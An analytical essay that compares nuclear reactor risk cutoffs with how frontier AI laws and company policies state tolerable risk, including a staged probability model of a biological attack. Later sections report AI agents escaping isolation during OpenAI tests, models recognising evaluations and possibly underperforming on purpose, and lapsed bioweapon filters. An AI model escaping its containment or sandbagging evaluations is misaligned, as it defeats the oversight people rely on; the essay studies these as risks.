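In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the owners of every operating plant to prepare portable pumps, generators and other equipment for events beyond the plant's design basis. It also told them to re-estimate their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods. Many plants had been designed decades earlier, and some of the new estimates were higher than the old ones.

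The NRC staff then drafted a rule to make these preparations permanent. Their final draft would also have required owners to show that the preparations would work against the re-evaluated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, requires plants to be able to keep the core, the containment and the spent fuel cool after losing their normal power and cooling. Owners must reasonably protect the equipment against natural hazards, but only those of the size assumed in the plant's design basis.

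Suppose a plant was designed for a 5-metre flood, the new estimate is 6.5 metres, and the owner keeps the portable pumps in a building that stays dry up to 5.5 metres. The storage meets the rule, yet a 6.5-metre flood could disable both the installed cooling systems and the pumps meant to replace them.

The majority, Chairman Kristine Svinicki and Commissioners Annie Caputo and David Wright, preferred to deal with the new hazards plant by plant, through reviews already under way, because the danger and the remedy varied from site to site. The NRC must also normally justify the cost of new requirements for existing plants unless they are needed for adequate protection of the public, and the majority did not think a general duty had met that test. Owners had already done much of the work, and the NRC could still order changes at any plant where a review showed they were necessary.

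The NRC had told owners to recalculate the hazards so that plants could prepare for them. Commissioners Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns thought the rule had lost the central lesson of Fukushima because, without a binding duty to use the new estimates, an owner could rely on an outdated one. They also saw the equipment and the new estimates as two parts of one response to the accident.

The dissenters had the stronger argument about the text, since equipment for events beyond the design basis needs protection against such events. The majority's approach could be as safe if the NRC followed up at every plant with a higher estimate, but that depends on future commissioners and staff, whereas a rule would bind owners until the NRC changed it. The IAEA recommends that operators evaluate hazards more severe than those in the design and show that portable equipment would be available afterwards, which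 is closer to the dissenters' view.

### No agreed number

Modro and colleagues complained in 2017 that there was no specific guidance on how to demonstrate practical elimination, and no agreed probability. An IAEA report had said that the latest designs could keep the frequency of early or large releases caused by failures inside the plant below one in a million per year. Modro and colleagues thought this might be too high to count as elimination. If 400 reactors each ran for 60 years at that rate, the chance of at least one such release would be about 2.4%.

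The 2024 guide addresses much of the complaint about method but still gives no numerical target. Designers might treat a target as a cutoff and stop once they had met it. A target would also be hard to apply to earthquakes and floods, whose frequencies are especially uncertain. But without one, two regulators can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether an accident is "extremely unlikely". A regulator could publish a target as a minimum and still require the engineering case, which would make decisions easier to compare while keeping the rule in paragraph 4.35.

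### National differences

Countries disagree on definitions and classifications as well as on the cutoff. Some define an early release separately for each site, according to how quickly the authorities there could protect people. Others define a large release by comparing it with the limit for core melt accidents. Some treat a very rare single failure as a design basis accident, which requires conservative analysis, while others treat it as a design extension condition, which does not. The IAEA's *Current Approaches to the Analysis of Design Extension Conditions with Core Melting* found in 2021 that there was still no common understanding of these conditions, and attributed this largely to the complexity of core melts and the shortage of experimental data.

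A design that satisfies one regulator may need changes in another country, which raises costs. But the IAEA leaves safety to national authorities, and some differences between their requirements are reasonable. A plant near a large city, for example, needs more time for an evacuation than one on a remote coast.

### A new word for "incredible"?

The more serious worry is that designers will use "practically eliminated" as their predecessors used "incredible", as a reason to do nothing further. The two ideas overlap for a burst vessel, where the IAEA notes that some countries make the same demonstration under names such as "incredibility of failure" or "break preclusion". The IAEA's standards also call for severe damage to fuel in the spent fuel pool to be practically eliminated, so designers do not provide equipment to deal with it. If the argument for ruling out either accident is wrong,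 the emergency plan may be almost the only protection left.

Defenders of practical elimination can point out that the designer must first document a case for each type of accident, and that this often leads to new equipment such as recombiners or dedicated cooling systems, whereas the AEC excluded Class 9 accidents without any analysis. Regulators who use the term also continue to warn of severe accidents. Joint Project cites a 2014 statement by WENRA and Europe's radiation protection authorities that a severe accident anywhere, including in Europe, could not be completely excluded.

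The defence works well for hydrogen, where a reviewer can inspect the equipment and test how it performs. For the vessel, the claim still rests mainly on the quality of the steel and the inspections. That may be good enough, but the reviewer should treat it as an argument that could be wrong, not as proof that the accident cannot happen.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

While the NRC revises its reactor rules, Britain is reconsidering how much effort to devote to very small risks. In 2025 the prime minister asked John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to lead a review of nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and concluded that regulators often make decisions that are too conservative for the risk involved. Fingleton's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants the government,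 instead of individual regulators, to define what level of risk is tolerable. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it also recommended legally binding directions on how regulators interpret "as low as reasonably practicable".

The taskforce said it did not intend to weaken safety, and expected safety to improve if regulators spent less time on minor matters. World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce* reports that the Office for Nuclear Regulation replied that it was ready to remove unnecessary burdens while maintaining rigorous standards. The government published its plan for carrying out the 47 recommendations about three months after the final report, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. In Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, the Treasury says the government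 is taking all of them forward and expects to finish by the end of 2027.

There is a good argument for letting ministers set the standard, because how much risk to tolerate is a political question and voters can hold ministers responsible for the answer. A clear standard might also stop a regulator from demanding expensive changes that barely reduce the risk.

But a new interpretation of "reasonably practicable" could greatly reduce what designers must do about rare accidents without changing any cutoff. Suppose an accident would cause £100 billion of damage and has an estimated frequency of one in 10 million per year. A device costing £5 million would halve that frequency for 60 years. Its expected benefit is:

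0.5 × 0.0000001 × 60 × £100 billion = £300,000

On this estimate, the device costs about 17 times what it saves. If the true frequency were 1 in 500,000 per year, the benefit would be £6 million and the device would be worth buying. Regulators told to compare the cost with the best estimate alone would reject it. It would be safer to require them to make the comparison at the upper end of the plausible range as well, at least for accidents that could cause a large release.

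The taskforce also wants to revise the limits on population near reactor sites and the default size of emergency planning areas to reflect the safety of modern designs. Smaller areas are compatible with the IAEA guide if authorities keep a plan they could extend in a worse accident. If they based the areas only on accidents that designers have not practically eliminated, the emergency plan would depend on the argument that the other accidents can be ruled out, even though the plan is supposed to protect people if that argument is wrong.

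## How much risk frontier AI rules and company policies tolerate

Nuclear regulators disagree about whether a large release should be rarer than one in a million or one in 10 million per year. The main laws and company policies on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, contain no comparable figure. They describe the harms to be prevented, sometimes with a number of deaths, but for the tolerable probability they use words such as "acceptable", "foreseeable" and "low".

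### Thresholds for risk and for capability

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability of a given harm. A company might refuse to release a model that raises the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to guide someone with a science degree through making a known biological weapon.

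Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, examined how risk thresholds and capability thresholds should work together. Capability is easier to measure than risk, because testers can give a model tasks and see how it does. But risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself. A developer that ignores these factors may set its capability threshold too high or too low.

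They therefore proposed starting from a risk threshold and working back to a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator tolerates an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack. Suppose also that 20 groups a year attempt one, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The tolerable increase for each group is:

0.0001 / 20 = 5 in a million

The capability threshold is then the point at which a model would raise a group's chance of success from 10 to 15 in a million. If safeguards stop nine out of ten groups from getting the model's help, the tolerable increase for the remaining groups is ten times larger. If 200 groups attempt an attack, the tolerable increase is a tenth as large, although the model is the same.

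How strict a threshold is also depends on which scenarios it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. A developer with separate limits for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control would likewise need to set each one lower than a single limit on the combined risk.

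Koessler and her co-authors saw risk thresholds as a way for a company to divide its safety effort consistently, since deaths from a cyberattack and from a virus can be counted in the same unit. Another advantage they saw was that a limit set in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the analysts found is acceptable. They worried mainly that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There is little data from past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

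One proposal is that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Crossing a threshold might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. That seems right while risk estimates are poor, but a threshold that never forces a decision gives a company little reason to change its plans.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". They were free to define these by capability, and capability thresholds became the usual choice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that such thresholds mainly show that harm is possible and often leave out how likely it is. Researchers have begun to estimate that likelihood, and one group has built nine models of cyberattacks that break each attack into stages and combine the stage estimates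 into an overall risk.

### Marginal risk

Another approach is to measure *marginal risk*, the increase over some baseline. This makes sense for a danger that already exists, such as cybercrime, because a developer is not responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and her co-authors advise stating the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart disease would mean hundreds of thousands more deaths a year worldwide, while the same rise for shark attacks would mean less than one.

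How small a model's added risk looks depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compared their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk from its predecessor, every step looks small, but the total risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level. Comparison with competitors has a similar problem, because each company can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

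A fixed baseline prevents this slow increase. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI measured how much a model helps with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. European transport regulators have a stricter version, under which a new system must pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. This rule would forbid an AI developer from accepting even a small marginal risk.

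### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to promise a limit on absolute risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", but gave no figure for "acceptable".

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" at each capability threshold. For models that could help people make known biological or chemical weapons, the argument should be that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic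 harm.

Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations alone. It reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay development and deployment, if needed, in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead with a model capable enough to automate AI research but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors with models that capable can make such an argument, and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

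The numbers in the policy describe capability. For example, one threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. If computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. An outsider could check a claim about that threshold, at least roughly, but could not work out from it how likely a catastrophe would be.

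The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors, must also approve the decision. This is a useful check on the argument that other developers are taking the same risks, although everyone involved is part of the company's own governance.

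### What "very low" and "low" mean

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated four dangers:

| Danger | Rating |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotaging an organisation that relies on them | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

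Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that these reports "quantify risk", but the policy does not define the ratings, and the February summary gives no probabilities for them. The closest thing to a definition is a pair of examples about sabotage. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work, and "highly plausible" if models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

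Anthropic gives no figure for its "very low" rating, which matters because the harm is so large. The sabotage it has in mind would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose that likelihood is 1% and the catastrophe would kill a billion people. Raising it to 1.5% adds five million expected deaths. A "very low" chance of such sabotage then corresponds to 5,000 expected deaths if it means 1 in 1,000, and to five if it means 1 in a million.

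Anthropic calls the risk "not negligible", so it is not claiming that the risk is de minimis. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had already called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic justifies the risk by saying that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business lets it do beneficial things. In HSE's terms, that is an argument that the risk is tolerable, but here the company that benefits is also the one weighing the risk against the benefits.

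In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (AI models acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's analysis of the 186-page report, describes the report as treating misalignment more formally than the other dangers. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a worse rating, but without a scale, readers cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

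Outside reviewers have questioned the evidence for the ratings. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw unpublished material about automated research and concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" risk rating. That does not mean METR thought the risk was high.

The February rating also did not reflect a safeguard failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report had listed real-time filters among the protections behind its rating for known weapons. A developer that had stated a probability could have recalculated it once the gap came to light, which would have shown readers how much the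 gap mattered.

### Six sets of words

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also rely on capability thresholds. The table compares their 2025 frameworks and Anthropic's current policy with the main legal texts.

| Document | Harm that counts | Wording for tolerable risk | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | A "strong argument" for safety, as a recommendation to the industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
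| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe harm" | Risks reduced to "manageable levels" | An internal governance body |
| EU Code of Practice | Risks to society from powerful models, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | "Acceptable", by criteria the company sets | The company, supervised by the EU's AI Office |
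| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk | The company, with fines for breaking its own policy |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | The company, with state enforcement |

OpenAI's framework also let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. These conditions are sensible, but the level of risk tolerated can still depend on how the least careful developer behaves.

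#### The European code

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a *systemic risk*, a large-scale risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities. The act covers the "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects of such models. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025.

Signatories to the code must define measurable levels of risk, mainly in terms of capability, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They must allow a safety margin and justify their criteria. If the risk is unacceptable, they must not simply go ahead. The code therefore requires companies to set a limit on risk and keep to it, which the American laws do not, but it lets them choose the limit and express their risk estimates in numbers or words.

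#### California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risk and follow it, but it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes some serious harms.

One of these limits is the word "foreseeable". The Tokyo High Court's ruling on Fukushima depended heavily on whether the tsunami was foreseeable. An AI developer could similarly argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen a new kind of accident.

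The other limit is that more than 50 casualties, or $1 billion in damage, must come from a single incident. If a model helped with 100 separate attacks that each killed ten people, none would meet the casualty threshold, although 1,000 people would have died. Splitting a reactor hazard into pieces gets each piece under a cutoff in the same way.

Fines for breaking a published policy can reach $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives cautious company lawyers a reason to avoid numerical limits, because a promise to keep a yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 could be checked against the company's own estimates, while a breach of a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is hard to prove.

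The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. "Unreasonable" is vague too, but courts have long experience of deciding what it means in negligence cases. Amendments later dropped the ban and brought the law, due to take effect in January 2027, closer to California's.

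### Scoring the companies

Stelling and colleagues, all at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without measurable conditions. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices.

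There are good reasons to treat the scores with caution. The benchmark came from a framework that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had also helped write, and a company that rejects that framework would not accept its weights. The scores also measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. The low marks on risk tolerance are the study's most reliable result, because anyone can check whether a company's policy states a limit.

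### Proposed numbers, and why companies avoid them

People have more often suggested ways to arrive at a number than proposed one. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI would escape human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton's reported limit for the atomic bomb. Even with that estimate, someone would still have to decide how high a probability is acceptable.

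Koessler and her co-authors suggest counting risk over 12 months and including harm anywhere in the world, but they do not recommend a probability. They say a regulator could choose one by looking at the risks people already accept, copying another industry's limit, or comparing costs and benefits. Copying still leaves a wide choice, because the limits that regulators accept for accidents with 1,000 deaths range from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

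A cost-benefit calculation would have to put a value on the benefits of AI. Maritime regulators, who faced a similar problem, used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides per death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. For AI, revenue would miss benefits such as scientific discoveries and would count income from harmful uses as a benefit.

Developers mostly say they avoid fixed numbers because the science is immature. Anthropic once aimed for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power between its tests and the next capability threshold. It dropped the figure in 2024 because it could not predict so precisely how models would improve. It now also considers a list of required safeguards for future models "overly rigid". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the 2026 rewrite says that some of the old requirements were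 also distorting the company's safety work.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Koessler and her co-authors worked, partly accepts this defence. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company will not keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The science of measuring these risks is immature, which is a good reason not to let a number decide whether a company releases a model. It is a weaker reason not to state a tolerance, because how much risk is acceptable is a value judgment that does not depend on how well anyone can measure the risk. A company could publish a limit of, say, 1 in 10,000 per year and admit that it cannot yet show it meets that limit. Readers would then know the company's goal and could see if it later relaxed the limit.

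Koessler and her co-authors consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit on risk. Anthropic likewise thinks that third parties should eventually decide which developers have made an adequate case for safety. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for public input, including panels that bring together people with different interests. Until an outside body sets the limit, each company sets its own whenever it decides to release a model, even if it never writes the number down.

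## Whether an AI catastrophe scenario can be argued below a cutoff

An AI developer that publishes no limit on risk could still argue that a particular catastrophe is too improbable to matter, as reactor designers do with aircraft crashes. Biological weapons are a good test case because company policies describe that danger in the most detail. The developer would follow the method used for reactors, which is to define the event, break it into stages, estimate the probability of each stage, multiply the probabilities, and compare the result with a cutoff. This method can easily produce a figure below a nuclear cutoff, but it is much harder to find evidence that the figure is right.

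### A worked attempt

The event here is a small group using the model to cause, in a given year, an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. This covers every group and every method, so nobody can get the event below the cutoff by splitting it into less likely scenarios. A line drawn through HSE's criterion for large accidents allows that death toll at most once in 10 million years. Because HSE's criterion marks the limit of what is tolerable, and a risk should be smaller than that to be ignored, one in 10 million per year is a generous cutoff for ignoring the event.

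*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages. The table uses these stages with invented numbers. Each percentage is the chance that a group completes a stage after completing all the earlier ones.

| Stage | Main barrier | Without the model | With the model | Deliberately high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Knowledge | 20% | 90% | 100% |
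| Obtaining the agent | Physical access, supplier checks | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Modifying it | Laboratory skill | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Preparing it for use | Laboratory skill | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Releasing it | Practical difficulty | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Escaping detection | Institutions | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Groups trying per year | | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| **Successful attacks per year** | | **1 in 100 million** | **9 in 100 million** | **1 in 100** |

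The calculation for groups with the model is:

5 × 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00000009

The model makes each group nine times more likely to succeed, but the event still falls below the cutoff. Help with planning adds little as long as the physical stages remain hard, and Anterola and colleagues accept this reasoning within its limits.

A nuclear analyst would go on to screen with a bounding estimate, and the one in the last column is 100,000 times the cutoff. For aircraft crashes, engineers can narrow such a gap by studying crash records and the strength of concrete, but there is little comparable evidence for a biological attack.

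### Stages that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is exact only if each estimate assumes success at the earlier stages. Someone who asks a different expert about each stage is likely to get averages over all groups instead. Suppose that 1 group in 100 includes skilled scientists, who would succeed half the time at each of the two laboratory stages. If 5% of the groups that manage to modify the agent are skilled, those groups' average chance of completing the next stage is about 3%, compared with 1% for all groups. Anterola and colleagues deal with this by making separate estimates for novices, expert teams and others.

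Some stages also offer more than one route. If there are three independent ways to obtain the agent and each has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.99³ = about 3%

These two corrections raise the result to about 8 in 10 million per year, eight times the cutoff, although the experts' averages have not changed.

The number of groups is not fixed either, because more people may try if success looks more likely. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that their method leaves out this link. If the AI model attracted 50 groups a year instead of five, the risk would rise another tenfold.

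The method also assigns zero probability to any pathway the analysts did not model. Murray and colleagues say they did this for simplicity and do not claim to have covered every path. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in one company's published model of biological and chemical risk, which described a single pathway and did not explain why there were no others. This is completeness uncertainty again and, as with sabotage of a reactor, somebody may be actively looking for the missing scenarios.

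### Where the numbers would come from

A reactor analyst can count aircraft crashes, but Anterola and colleagues point out that for biological attacks, nobody has observed the number of serious attempts, the chance of completing all the stages, or the death toll of a successful attack. Analysts therefore can't check a model against outcomes and have to rely on structured expert opinion.

Tests of AI models help with some of the stages. Most measure knowledge useful for planning and laboratory work, and the planning tests are now too easy to distinguish between models. Researchers have no agreed tests for preparing or releasing an agent, the stages where the barriers in the table lower the result most.

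Experiments on people come closer to testing the whole task, but their results are hard to turn into probabilities. In a 2024 experiment by the research organisation RAND, attack plans written with the help of a language model were not significantly more viable than plans written with the internet alone. The experiment scored whole plans and did not estimate the chance of success at each stage. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples were small, that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and that the drop might be noise.

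### How much testing can prove

A developer might instead test its safeguards many times and report that they never failed. If a safeguard fails in a fraction p of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = 3.0 and p = 3 / n

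After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and one in 10 million takes 30 million. A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. By the same arithmetic, fifty years without an attack of this kind show only that the yearly frequency was probably below 6%, and they are weak evidence about years in which attackers have better tools.

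Testers can use software to send a model 3 million prompts, but they cannot run 3 million laboratory trials with people. Even with prompts, the trials have to be independent and representative. If a tester produces 3 million prompts by rewording 300 requests, and the model responds similarly to each rewording, the evidence is closer to that from 300 trials. Attackers will also look for requests that the testers did not think of.

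The yearly risk depends on the number of attempts as well as the failure rate per attempt. At a failure rate of one in a million, someone who automates 100,000 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of getting through.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. If a model recognised 99% of the trials as tests and behaved well in all of those, only 30,000 of 3 million trials would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the limit would be 1 in 10,000. A model could also do worse than it is able to on ability tests it recognises, which Anterola and colleagues mention as another possible explanation for the Opus 4.6 result. Ziosi and colleagues add that testers often give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it may have later.

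### The model cannot do it

A developer that can show its model is unable to help cause a catastrophe does not need millions of trials. This *inability argument* is AI safety's closest equivalent to a proof that a reactor accident is physically impossible. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge and skill, it doesn't matter how many people try to misuse it or how good its filters are.

An AI model's inability to do something differs from a physical impossibility, such as a tsunami reaching the middle of a continent, because a later model may be able to do it. On a test of practical virology knowledge, GPT-4o scored about 30% in 2024 and GPT-5.5 scored about 52% in April 2026, while human experts scored about 22%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in bioscience could perform at or above expert level with a language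 model's help. Those tasks were done on computers, so the study does not show that novices could do the laboratory work, but it weakens any argument that relies on a shortage of expertise.

The laboratory stages may also become easier. Anterola and colleagues cite systems that design experiments, guide people through procedures or operate equipment. None of this work demonstrated a complete weapon, but Anterola and colleagues conclude that the physical barriers need monitoring and should not count as permanent. An argument that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe also covers only the version that testers examined. If a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can train it further or remove its safeguards.

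By 2026 companies had largely stopped relying on the argument that their models were unable to help with known weapons. They still made this argument about new or more dangerous weapons in their *system cards*, the reports they publish with new models. Anterola and colleagues summarize four cards from the first half of 2026.

| Model | Known weapons | New or more dangerous weapons |
|---|---|---|
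| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Treated as over the threshold | Ruled out, though "less clear" than before |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April | Treated as over the threshold | Ruled out |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Treated as over the threshold | Ruled out |
| GPT-5.5, April | Treated as over the threshold | Tests aimed to rule it out |

Whether a model meets a threshold can depend heavily on the threshold's wording. In its card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that the threshold for new weapons, read literally, covers "many models already", since they give experts significant help. Anthropic argued that this reading misses the danger the threshold was written for, and said it would probably revise the text. That may well be right, but a company that rewrites a threshold when its models arguably meet it should explain why the new version is more accurate and not merely looser.

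### The model cannot get out, or cannot get through

If a model is capable enough to do harm, the argument has to rest on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or isolation that keeps a model under test away from the outside world. If a filter failed once in 1,000 attempts and a separate monitor missed one in 1,000 of those failures, multiplying the two rates would give one in a million.

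Events in 2026 gave reasons to distrust that multiplication. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened its isolation and paused its largest planned training run of one type after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes how an agent in training got access to a public chatbot in September. The lapse in Anthropic's biological weapons filters showed that the other kind of safeguard can fail too.

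An analyst who had assumed perfect isolation would have screened out the OpenAI escapes. Agents in training carry out enormous numbers of tasks, so the failure rate per task may have been tiny. But a cutoff applies to the frequency per year, and at least two escapes happened within a few months, the second after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. The incidents did not cause a catastrophe and provide little direct evidence about biological weapons, but they show that isolation failed far more often than any nuclear cutoff would allow. Isolation alone therefore cannot justify screening out a scenario.

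Unlike water kept out of a generator room, a capable model may also search for a way through its barriers. The skill that defeats one barrier may help it defeat the next, as in the biological example. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI accepts that developers should not rely on isolation alone. The company says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal use that involves tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This defence in depth is a better answer than a low probability estimate, but later models may break barriers that today's models fail to break.

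### What forecasters say

When there is no record of past events to count, analysts can ask people to judge the probability directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports how 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters judged the risk of a human-caused epidemic with about 100,000 deaths or more. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel about AI disasters in general for its survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The table compares their answers with a calculation by the researcher Righetti.

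| Event | Who | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic, 100,000 deaths, in one year | Median expert | 0.3%, or 1.5% if models reach certain capabilities |
| Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, in one year | Righetti | 0.15%, or 1.0% with certain capabilities |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | Median expert | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| The same, by 2100 | Median expert | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
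| AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050 | Public, experts, superforecasters | 35%, 62%, 70% |

(Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions.)

All of these figures are far above a nuclear cutoff. The lowest, 0.08% by 2030, is roughly 1 in 6,000 per year for an event that would kill over 800 million people. The median expert's estimate of 1.5% for an epidemic is 150,000 times the cutoff in the worked example, though the estimate also covers groups that don't use a model.

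The estimates also vary widely, partly because of their assumptions. Assuming rapid rather than slow progress multiplies the 2030 estimate by about 12. Righetti's figures differ between two versions of the same work. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, while the publisher's page for the report gives 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths. This difference is small for such a rough calculation, but larger than the gap that kept the Yucca Mountain volcano in the analysis.

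Forecasts of very rare events are hard to check, and someone who thinks an event is practically impossible may still write down 0.1%. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 0.1%. They are much better evidence against calling the scenario incredible, because a developer that did so would have to explain why most specialists' estimates were thousands of times too high.

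### The case for calculating anyway

SaferAI, the non-profit that scored company policies, thinks developers should build quantitative models despite these difficulties. In its method, experts consider tasks of increasing difficulty that an AI model might solve. For each task, they give a range for how likely an attacker would be to complete a given stage of an attack with a model that can solve it. Analysts then combine these ranges into a distribution of the total risk.

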